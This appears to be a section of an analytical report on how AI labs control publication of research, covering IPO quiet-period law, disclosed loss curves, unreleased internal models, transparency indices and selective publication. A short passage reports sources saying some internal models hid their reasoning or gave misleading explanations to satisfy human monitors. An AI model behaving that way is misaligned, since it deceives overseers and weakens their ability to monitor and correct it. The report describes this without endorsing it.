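| Likely main motive | Reputation and legal risk | Advantage over rivals | Advantage and reputation | Advantage over rivals |

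Google's 2020 policy is the best documented, because Reuters could compare drafts with published papers. Evidence about the other policies depends on what anonymous staff remember and are willing to share. Researchers whose papers are cleared easily have little reason to contact a journalist, so these reports probably make clearance sound harsher than it is for a typical paper. Outsiders can't tell how often the rules made a difference without knowing how many papers each lab reviewed and how many it refused.

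### Securities law as a further gate

A company that sells shares to the public has to be careful about what its researchers say during the sale. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, declared the registration statement effective the same day. A registration statement describes a company's business and its risks to investors. Anthropic expected trading to begin on 19 November and the sale to close on 20 November.

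US law restricts how a company may offer its shares before investors have an approved prospectus. The SEC's *Quiet Period* explains that regulators and courts interpret an "offer" broadly, to include communications that might generate public interest in the company. An enthusiastic blog post about a research breakthrough could therefore count as an offer even if it doesn't mention shares. According to Gibson Dunn's law firm guide *Communications During the IPO Process* (2025), the SEC can respond to a violation by delaying the sale, and buyers may gain the right to return their shares.

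Lawyers call the time of caution the quiet period. According to the SEC, federal securities law does not define the term, but the period lasts at least from the filing of the registration statement until the SEC declares it effective. For Anthropic, that minimum ended on 18 November. Gibson Dunn advises companies to keep quiet for another 25 days, a figure taken from SEC Rule 174 (eCFR, *Delivery of prospectus by dealers; exemptions under section 4(3) of the Act*), which requires dealers in newly listed shares to supply a prospectus for 25 calendar days. The count starts on the day the registration takes effect or the day the company first genuinely offers the shares to the public, whichever is later. Counting from 18 November, the last day is Sunday 13 December. The commentator Zvi gives the end of Anthropic's quiet period as 14 December, the next working day.

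The quiet period adds a legal review to a paper's clearance. Gibson Dunn recommends that lawyers review all public communications, approve every conference presentation in advance, and keep records to show that the company is not communicating more than it did before. It also suggests banning employees from posting company information online, even on personal accounts. This advice is for companies in general, and Anthropic's rules may be looser.

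Rule 169 (eCFR, *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act for certain communications*) still protects routine releases of factual business information. The company must have released that type of information before, in a similar manner and with similar timing. The usual people must release it, and they must intend it for readers such as customers, not for investors. A lab with an established research blog can probably keep posting on it, but disclosing something new about its models gets less protection.

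Anthropic's publications fit this pattern. On 3 December, within the 25 days, the company posted Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, about research into what happens inside its models. The post was hardly promotional, since Lindsey wrote that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published a second essay on slowing AI development, which Zvi's *AI #197* lists among the week's news.

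In a new kind of disclosure, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models, the same kind of prediction error as the loss in its GPT-4 report. Anthropic did not do the same. Zvi urged it to, but thought securities law might prevent it. Besides the quiet period, he mentioned Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over false or missing information in a registration statement. If Anthropic released an important figure weeks after its IPO, investors could ask why the statement had left it out. Zvi said he did not know how serious this risk was.

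Anthropic may simply dislike the measure, since it has said it prefers tests of what models can do. Microsoft has been publicly traded for decades and published its own score soon after OpenAI did, so a stock market listing does not rule out such disclosures. But a single AI model matters less to Microsoft's investors than to Anthropic's, and Microsoft was not going through an IPO. If Anthropic keeps its figures private well after 14 December, the quiet period will no longer explain why.

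Securities law can also require companies to disclose information. Zvi's *AI #193* noted that, before its IPO, Anthropic amended its registration statement to warn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company worried about its reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that warning, but investors who lost money could sue if it were left out.

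A stock market listing also affects what staff can be told. An employee who knows of an unpublished breakthrough may be breaking the law if she trades on it, which gives managers a reason to tell fewer people. Anthropic instead restricts how employees sell their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After two early chances to sell part of their holdings, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 for many of them. Because employees cannot trade in response to what they learn at work, executives can speak to them more freely.

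### One paper passes through the gates

An invented example shows how the gates work together. Ana, a researcher at a frontier lab, trains a model on wrong solutions to maths problems along with their corrections. The model reaches the usual score with 20% less compute. During testing, she also finds that the lab's current chatbot abandons a correct answer 30% of the time when the user insists that it is wrong. Her method lowers this to 10%. She finishes a draft of her paper on 1 March.

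Ana's research lead classifies the paper as strategic because any rival could use the method. Her manager approves it anyway, since the team is hiring and would benefit from the attention. The lawyers want two weeks to file a patent application. They also ask her to delete the 20% figure and the ratio of wrong to correct solutions. She repeats the experiment on a small public model, and the lab lets her report every setting for it.

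The safety reviewers worry that a fraudster who read the paper could learn to talk a customer service bot out of a correct refusal. They want the product team to fix the chatbot before publication, and the fix takes until 1 June. The press officer asks Ana to replace the chatbot's name with "a production model" and to open with the improvement. If the lab had been preparing an IPO, its securities lawyers would also have cut her closing sentence, which predicts that future models will cost far less to train.

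Ana agrees to everything except the press officer's request to drop the 30% figure. She appeals to the head of research, who lets the figure stay as long as the chatbot stays unnamed.

A six-month embargo then follows. If it runs from the day she finished the draft, it ends on 1 September and the repair adds no delay, but she waits until 1 December if it runs from the end of the repair. The start date can matter more to an author than any single reviewer, particularly when another group is working on the same idea.

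All the requests were defensible, but the published paper describes a method tested on a small model and a flaw in a chatbot that readers cannot identify. It omits the main reason the lab cared about the method, which was that it saves computing at full scale.

The outcome would have depended on Ana's employer. In 2020, Google's reviewers might have asked her only to remove the product's name. Under Dean's 2023 rule, she would have had to wait to publish until a product used her method. DeepMind might have refused to release the paper at all, because it combines the two kinds of research that former DeepMind researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release.

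### Authors learn what will pass

The next time Ana chooses a project, she will remember all this. Suppose that she can either compare her lab's model with its rivals or study a question of theory. She values a published comparison at 10 points and a published theory paper at 6, but expects the lab to release the comparison with a probability of 40% and the theory paper with a probability of 90%. Her expected rewards are

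comparison: 0.4 × 10 = 4.0

theory: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Suppose a researcher submits a theory paper instead of a comparison that she thinks would make the better paper, because she expects reviewers might refuse the comparison. If most of her colleagues reason the same way, the lab will approve nearly every paper its staff submit and can truthfully say that it rarely blocks research. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that researchers are free to publish what they like.

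Google's 2020 rule gave researchers a reason to avoid some topics, because it asked them to consult the lawyers before starting. A researcher with two good ideas, one of them about bias in a Google service, could avoid a round of meetings by choosing the other.

Authors can adapt their wording too. The manager's quoted request about the recommendation paper concerned tone, but the authors removed every reference to Google's products. They may have received further instructions, or they may have decided that leaving out product names would give the reviewers less to object to.

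Researchers form expectations about which papers will be cleared. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times in 2025. A researcher who believes this has little reason to spend weeks writing up a comparable discovery for publication, and may just post it in a chat channel.

Nobody knows how common this is, because nobody keeps a list of papers that researchers decided not to write. A change in the topics of a lab's papers after a new rule could have other causes. DeepMind was also giving its product teams more resources than its research teams, and Meta was pushing FAIR towards products, so researchers at both labs might have changed topics without any new review. Interviews with researchers who dropped a project would be more informative than comparing topics, if their confidentiality agreements let them talk.

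Some adaptation to expected reviews is harmless or even useful. An author who expects a safety review may leave out the instructions for an attack, and one who expects a sceptical lawyer may check her claims more carefully. Academics also write to please their referees, but referees at different journals disagree, so an unpopular idea has several chances of being published. A lab's reviewers all work for the same company, and their preferences all push its authors away from writing about flaws in its products or ideas that its rivals could use.

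## What outsiders cannot see

Reviewers can only clear or refuse work that somebody has written up. Much of what a frontier lab learns stays in chat posts, shared code and the memories of the people who ran the experiments. Outsiders can recover some of it by repeating the work or by studying the lab's products. The table estimates how well this works for seven kinds of internal result. Nobody has measured this directly, so the estimates are based on how researchers produce each kind.

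| Kind of knowledge | Can outsiders rediscover it? | Main cost | What the product gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Yes, by failing too | Time and computing for each dead end | Nothing, unless the lab sells the disappointing model |
| Ablations | In small models | One more training run per component | Almost nothing, since many changes arrive together |
| Scaling curves | For their own models and data | A series of ever larger runs | A few end points |
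| Data recipes | Partly | Many small runs; some data is not for sale | Some memorised text, but not the proportions |
| Architectures | Often | Engineers' time, and a run to check the design | Hints from speed and price |
| Raw reasoning traces | Only for open models | No spending recovers another model's traces | Often a summary |
| Results from unreleased models | By training an equally strong model | A frontier training run and the research before it | Nothing until release |

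### The price of rediscovery

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). MAI-Base-2 is a base model, which has learned to predict a huge body of text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. The run took about 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $44 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. An outsider would need ten more runs to test ten components of such a model separately. Academics therefore do these tests, called ablations, on small models and can't be sure that the results hold for large ones.

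Worse training methods make every run more expensive. Microsoft claims that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. If Microsoft is right, a group using DeepSeek's methods would have to spend roughly $175 million to $525 million to match a $44 million run. Even the low end is far beyond a university's budget.

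Small failed experiments are cheaper to repeat, but an academic who gets a disappointing result can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or he made a mistake. Outsiders sometimes see part of a failure when a company sells a disappointing model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gave the example of Grok 4. xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet people did not rate it as markedly better than smaller rivals. Some suspected that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had found, but nobody outside those labs could say which ones.

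Data recipes stay hidden even when a company releases its model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of this kind and found none that included the data recipe a common definition of open source requires. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, so full openness is possible. An outside researcher can test different mixtures of text on a small model but can't buy the conversations that a lab has collected from its own users.

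Architectures are easier to learn about. A developer that releases weights also has to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. For closed models, outsiders rely on leaks and guesswork. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, details that OpenAI left out of its own report.

### OpenAI publishes its prediction errors

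On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Hindustan Times noted that labs usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Pachocki conceded that the release gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He published anyway because he wanted labs to agree on limits to development, and they would need a shared measure to do so.

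Log-perplexity is the same average prediction error as the loss in the GPT-4 report, measured on held-out text or code (material kept out of training). For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on.

Suppose a model reads half a line of code and gives the four tokens that follow probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.2. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a log-perplexity of 0.

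OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that Pachocki did not name about 0.76. He associated GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation and GPT-4 with useful step-by-step reasoning. When OpenAI upgraded to the 0.76 model, it began resolving open problems in mathematics, and staff watched the answers arrive one after another in a Slack thread.

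These small differences add up over a long text. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76, which made a 100-token passage about ten billion times more probable.

Customers could not have worked out these numbers, because they don't have OpenAI's private code and they use models that have been trained further, not the base models OpenAI tested. The disclosure also leaves a lot out. It plots OpenAI's errors against time instead of computing power, so readers still can't fit the scaling curve the company used to predict GPT-4's performance.

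### Had pretraining stalled?

Transformer's article appeared in October 2025, when outsiders were arguing about whether scaling up pretraining still improved models. For years labs had improved each new model by pretraining it with far more computing power. Then in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

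Others expected only a pause. OpenAI's former chief research officer, Bob McGrew, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". You pointed out that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Labs had also found a cheaper way to improve models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, could turn an existing base model into a much better reasoner.

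The figures published in 2026 help to settle the argument, at least for OpenAI. Several come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, summarised in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic compared the prediction errors of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, its in-house version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| OpenAI model | Public release | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | AECI score |
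|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | — |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | — |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| Unnamed model that began resolving open mathematics problems | — | about 0.76 | 2.14 | — |

The people who said that OpenAI's base models had stopped improving were nearly right. Log-perplexity fell by only about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. Zvi reads OpenAI's plot as showing little progress as late as GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. This fits Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 was a modest pretraining run.

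Larger training runs still worked, though, and it was a mistake to conclude otherwise from GPT-4.5. Its log-perplexity was 0.876, the biggest improvement since GPT-4, but it lacked the additional training that made o1 and o3 good at reasoning. OpenAI's staff could see that they had a better base model, but customers couldn't separate the two stages of training and saw a slow, expensive chatbot that was worse than its rivals at coding.

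Products could also mislead in the other direction. Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI score rose by 22 points while log-perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI's gains came almost entirely from what it did with its base models after training them, but a customer who watched ChatGPT improve during those months might have assumed that the base models themselves were getting better.

The forecast of a pause has held up well. Zvi thinks OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the plot drops steeply in 2026. The reasons for the recovery are less certain. You's forecast was that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, so either labs built up computing power sooner than he thought or they found better methods. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work, but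 it does not say how much each contributed.

Anthropic's experience suggests that methods mattered a lot. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were below 10^26 FLOP, and many were far below. That is less than a tenth of the run that You had been waiting for. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but they can't see the experiments that let a lab get more out of each chip, so they are likely to give computing power too much credit.

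### How far to trust the curve

All of OpenAI's figures come from one company's code. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it gets no better at writing letters or answering medical questions. Pachocki acknowledged this problem for the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on so little code that their scores on it would be a poor measure of their general abilities. He chose the codebase because OpenAI relies on those numbers most.

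Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small test set makes scores noisier, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce a steady fall in errors across several models. A leak could produce one, because code resembling the test snapshot in the newest models' training data would lower their errors without any real progress. The sharp improvement in mathematics makes it hard to believe that the whole fall is an artefact, but it doesn't help in judging how steep the true curve is.

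The flat stretch may also have a technical explanation. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a line of code into four tokens, with an average error of 0.9 per token, and another's cuts it into three, with an average error of 1.2. The total error is 3.6 for both, so the models predict the line equally well, but the second has the higher average and looks worse. An uncorrected tokenizer change could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain why the later models up to o3 stayed so close to GPT-4o, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

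*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even an accurate log-perplexity can favour a weaker model over a more accurate but overconfident one. For example, two models might each make ten predictions. Model A is right nine times, giving the correct token a probability of 99% each time, but gives it only 0.01% in the tenth case. Model B is right eight times, giving the correct token 60% each time, and gives it 30% in the other two cases. Model A's log-perplexity is 0.93, which is worse than Model B's 0.65. Across many checkpoints from a model's training, the paper found that such reversals were mainly due to shifts between the training and test data. This is a further reason to be careful with a test set as unusual as one company's code.

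Equal steps on the curve may not mean equal steps in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction error to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. Pachocki makes a similar point about the lowest errors. Nobody can predict code perfectly, because programmers make arbitrary choices, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. When little avoidable error is left, a small reduction could bring a large gain in ability.

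Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. Zvi is not convinced that lower errors caused the jump in mathematics at all, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. To test this, OpenAI would have to give base models with different errors the same further training and compare the results. It has not published such an experiment.

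### Microsoft and Anthropic respond

Almost immediately afterward, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 and said the model was close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data, with permission, and the same tokenizer, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested using bits per byte for other labs. This measure divides the total error by the length of the text, so it gives the same answer for both tokenizers in the example above.

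MAI-Base-2 does not prove that another company can rediscover what OpenAI knows for the price of one training run. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, according to Exame, and may have learned a good deal from its partner. The $44 million for the training run also leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

Zvi had wondered whether securities law would stop Anthropic from publishing its own figures. Anthropic published them on 4 December, ten days before the date Zvi gave for the end of its quiet period. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share such data, and released Anthropic's own curve in return. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but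 not their heights, because each lab uses its own data and units.

Kaplan disagreed with Pachocki about using log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to set limits, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. A limit on log-perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show the same pattern, so the gap between pretraining and ability is less likely to be a quirk of one company's code.

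Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang also called for caution that November, but mentioned no figures from Meta. Zvi asked Google for its numbers too. By early December, press coverage of the exchange cited scores only from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

### How long models stay inside

An unreleased model is one that a lab has trained and uses internally but does not offer to the public. Outsiders usually learn of such a model only when the lab mentions it, so they can't tell how old it is. They can work out a minimum age by counting the time between the first public sign of the model and the last time somebody described it as unreleased.

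On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report on models that the two companies were keeping internal. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, one of these was an OpenAI model that had helped to prove hundreds of mathematical results, presumably the same model that produced the manuscripts. Anthropic's curve ends with three internal models dated August, September and November 2026, all still unreleased in early December.

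| Unreleased model | Existed by | Still unreleased on | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 October 2026 | 24 November | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic, August | 31 August 2026 | 4 December | 13 weeks |
| Anthropic, September | 30 September 2026 | 4 December | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic, November | 30 November 2026 | 4 December | 4 days |

The real gaps are longer, since OpenAI must have had its model for some time before it could collect 722 manuscripts. A lab may not release a model because it was only an experiment or because a better one replaced it, so an old unreleased model doesn't necessarily mean the lab is secretly ahead. Of Anthropic's three, 凤凰网 singles out the November model as clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude that customers could use.

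Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what the best systems can do and what people can control. Some were debating whether future models should stay internal for good. Her report, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, said the companies had more powerful systems than those on sale. This part is easy to believe, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own curves both end with an internal model that has a lower prediction error than their released ones. The sources also said that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Outsiders cannot check that without the models or their raw reasoning traces, and even staff who read the traces may miss reasoning that a model does not write down.

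Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can verify a result without seeing the system that produced it. Axios also said that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Experts can check such a proof line by line, but they can't learn from it how many attempts the model needed, how much help it had or how often it produces convincing but wrong arguments.

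Academics who study models with downloadable weights are further behind. Mozilla estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. That estimate covers released models. If a lab's best internal model were three months ahead of its products, a researcher using the best open model would be more than seven months behind the lab's staff.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

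Single disclosures like OpenAI's don't show whether companies are becoming more open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is meant to measure this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each one on which a company disclosed enough. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The team asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information itself for six that had not, including Anthropic.

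The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM got 95, the index's highest score ever, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Of the six companies assessed in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

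Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists six companies that scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and design: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

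The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. The team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advised caution for that reason. It also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores average only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

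Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the best. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the team contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025.

The index gives a limited view of what labs keep internal. A company could score well by describing its released model thoroughly while saying nothing about a stronger one it uses internally. None of the 100 indicators covers training loss or failed experiments, so OpenAI would probably have gained no points for the figures it published in November 2026.

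## How selective release distorts the published record

Selective release makes some kinds of result much more common in a lab's published work than in its internal research, so readers can draw false conclusions even if every paper is accurate. If the lab instead published a random tenth of its experiments, outsiders would know less than its staff, but their picture of the work would be roughly right.

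### Eleven true papers

In a hypothetical example, a lab tests 100 ideas for improving its models. Ten work and are commercially valuable, another ten work but would be of little use to a rival, and 80 fail. The lab is most secretive about its valuable successes, and its staff seldom write up failures.

| Result | Ideas tested | Share released | Papers | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, valuable | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
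| Works, not valuable | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Fails | 80 | 5% | 4 | 76 |
| All | 100 | 11% | 11 | 89 |

Outsiders see 11 papers, and 7 of them report a success. An academic who took these papers as typical would conclude that 64% of the lab's ideas work, when only 20% do. The academic would also think that most of the successes were minor, because only 1 of the 7 published successes is commercially valuable, compared with half of all the ideas that worked.

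Publishing more can make the record less accurate. If the lab released all ten of the less valuable successes, outsiders would see 15 papers and a success rate of 73%, which is even further from the true rate.

A reader who knew the release rates could correct for them. Dividing the number of released papers in each category by that category's release rate gives 1 / 0.1 = 10 valuable successes, 6 / 0.6 = 10 other successes and 4 / 0.05 = 80 failures. But outsiders don't know the rates, and the lab may not know them either. The correction is also sensitive to chance. If the lab had happened to release two valuable successes instead of one, the estimate would be 20 instead of 10.

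Readers can't work out what was withheld, however carefully they read the published papers. Another lab, much better at choosing ideas, might test 100, find that 64 work, and release a random 11% of all its results. It would also publish about seven successes and four failures, so nobody could tell the two labs apart by counting their papers.

### What to conclude from silence

Academics also draw conclusions from the absence of papers. Suppose a doctoral student wants to train a model on easy texts first and hard ones later. A large lab could have tried this by now but has published nothing about it. He has to decide whether the lack of a paper is a reason to drop the idea.

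Let p be the probability he would otherwise give to the idea working, and t the probability that the lab has tested it. The lab releases a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures. The idea works and the lab stays silent with probability p(1 − ta). The lab stays silent for any reason with probability 1 − t(pa + (1 − p)b). Dividing the first by the second gives

P(works given silence) = p(1 − ta) / (1 − t(pa + (1 − p)b))

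Suppose a student thinks an idea has a 20% chance of working and an 80% chance of having been tried by a lab that releases 5% of its failures. If the lab releases 90% of its successes, finding no paper from it lowers his estimate that the idea works to about 7%, and he should probably look for another project. If the lab releases only 10% of its successes, finding no paper tells him almost nothing, because his estimate falls only to about 19%.

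Silence from several secretive labs adds little evidence. If three labs independently tested and released ideas at these rates, and all three were silent, the estimate would still be 18% with a 10% release rate for successes, but below 1% with a 90% rate.

If a lab releases successes and failures at the same rate, its silence about an idea is no evidence of whether the idea works. If it releases failures more readily, its silence slightly suggests that the idea works. A student deciding whether to pursue an idea therefore needs to know how the lab handles that kind of result. Someone who learned the field in 2017, when Google published the Transformer in full, may assume that labs today release far more of their results than they do, and so give up too easily on ideas they haven't published.

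### Why silence need not mean bad news

The formula's release rates are fixed. Economists who study disclosure ask which rates a firm would choose if it knew its audience would draw conclusions from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic answer in 1981. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's low lifetime costs. A sensible customer will wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

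Suppose that every lab has run the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100, and that readers know they have. The labs with the best scores publish them. Readers then assume that the other labs did worse, so a lab with a middling score looks better if it publishes too. Once it has, readers think even less of the labs that still haven't published, and the best of those now has a reason to publish. In the end, only a lab with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer that any lab that stays silent scored 0.

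This result depends on strong assumptions. Readers must know that the lab has a score, the lab must be able to prove it without expense or other harm to itself, and everyone must agree on what the score means. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines what happens when the audience can't be sure that a manager has any information to disclose.

Dye's argument can be applied to the safety test. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a lab never ran it, and that all scores are equally likely. A lab with a poor score can now hide among those that have none. Readers credit a silent lab with the average for all silent labs, tested or not, and a lab publishes only if its score is higher than that. If t is again the probability that a lab ran the test, the cut-off, as a share of the top score, is

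√(1 − t) / (1 + √(1 − t))

If readers are 80% sure that a lab ran the test, the cut-off for publishing is a score of 31. Labs that score lower stay silent, and readers treat them as if they had scored 31. If readers were 99% sure, the cut-off would fall to 9. Knowing that a lab ran a test is therefore useful even if the lab doesn't publish its score.

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) presents a theory of selective disclosure that covers two kinds of information. Disclosing proprietary information could change a company's future earnings, while disclosing nonproprietary information would affect its share price but not those earnings. Dye thought it obvious why managers rarely disclose proprietary information, and he sought to explain why they also hold back nonproprietary information.

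A lab may say nothing about a better training method because the method works and is proprietary. Outsiders can't tell this apart from a failed experiment or one that nobody ran, which is why the student's estimate barely moved. Silence about a score that a lab usually reports is more suspicious, because the lab almost certainly has the number and a good score would reveal very little about how it built the model.

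### The antidepressant trials

Nobody outside a frontier lab has a full list of its experiments to compare with its papers, but drug regulators have such lists for trials. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and then searched for a published report of each trial.

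| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | — | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. The FDA's files contained 74 trials, of which 38, or 51%, were positive. The published reports also exaggerated how well the drugs worked, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

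Missing papers explain only about half of the gap between 51% and 94%. If the companies had published the same 51 trials but described each one as the FDA saw it, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from the 11 trials whose published reports conveyed a better result than the FDA had found. Every paper in the invented example was accurate, so it is fairer to compare that example with the rise from 51% to 73%.

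A larger set of 105 trials, which includes these 74, shows a similar pattern. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* reports that the FDA considered half of them positive. Leaving some trials unpublished raised the positive share among those readers saw to 68%, and changes to the reported outcomes raised it to 81%. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

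Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had accurately published all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same measure). In the meantime, medical journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues believe these rules played a major part in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it anyway.

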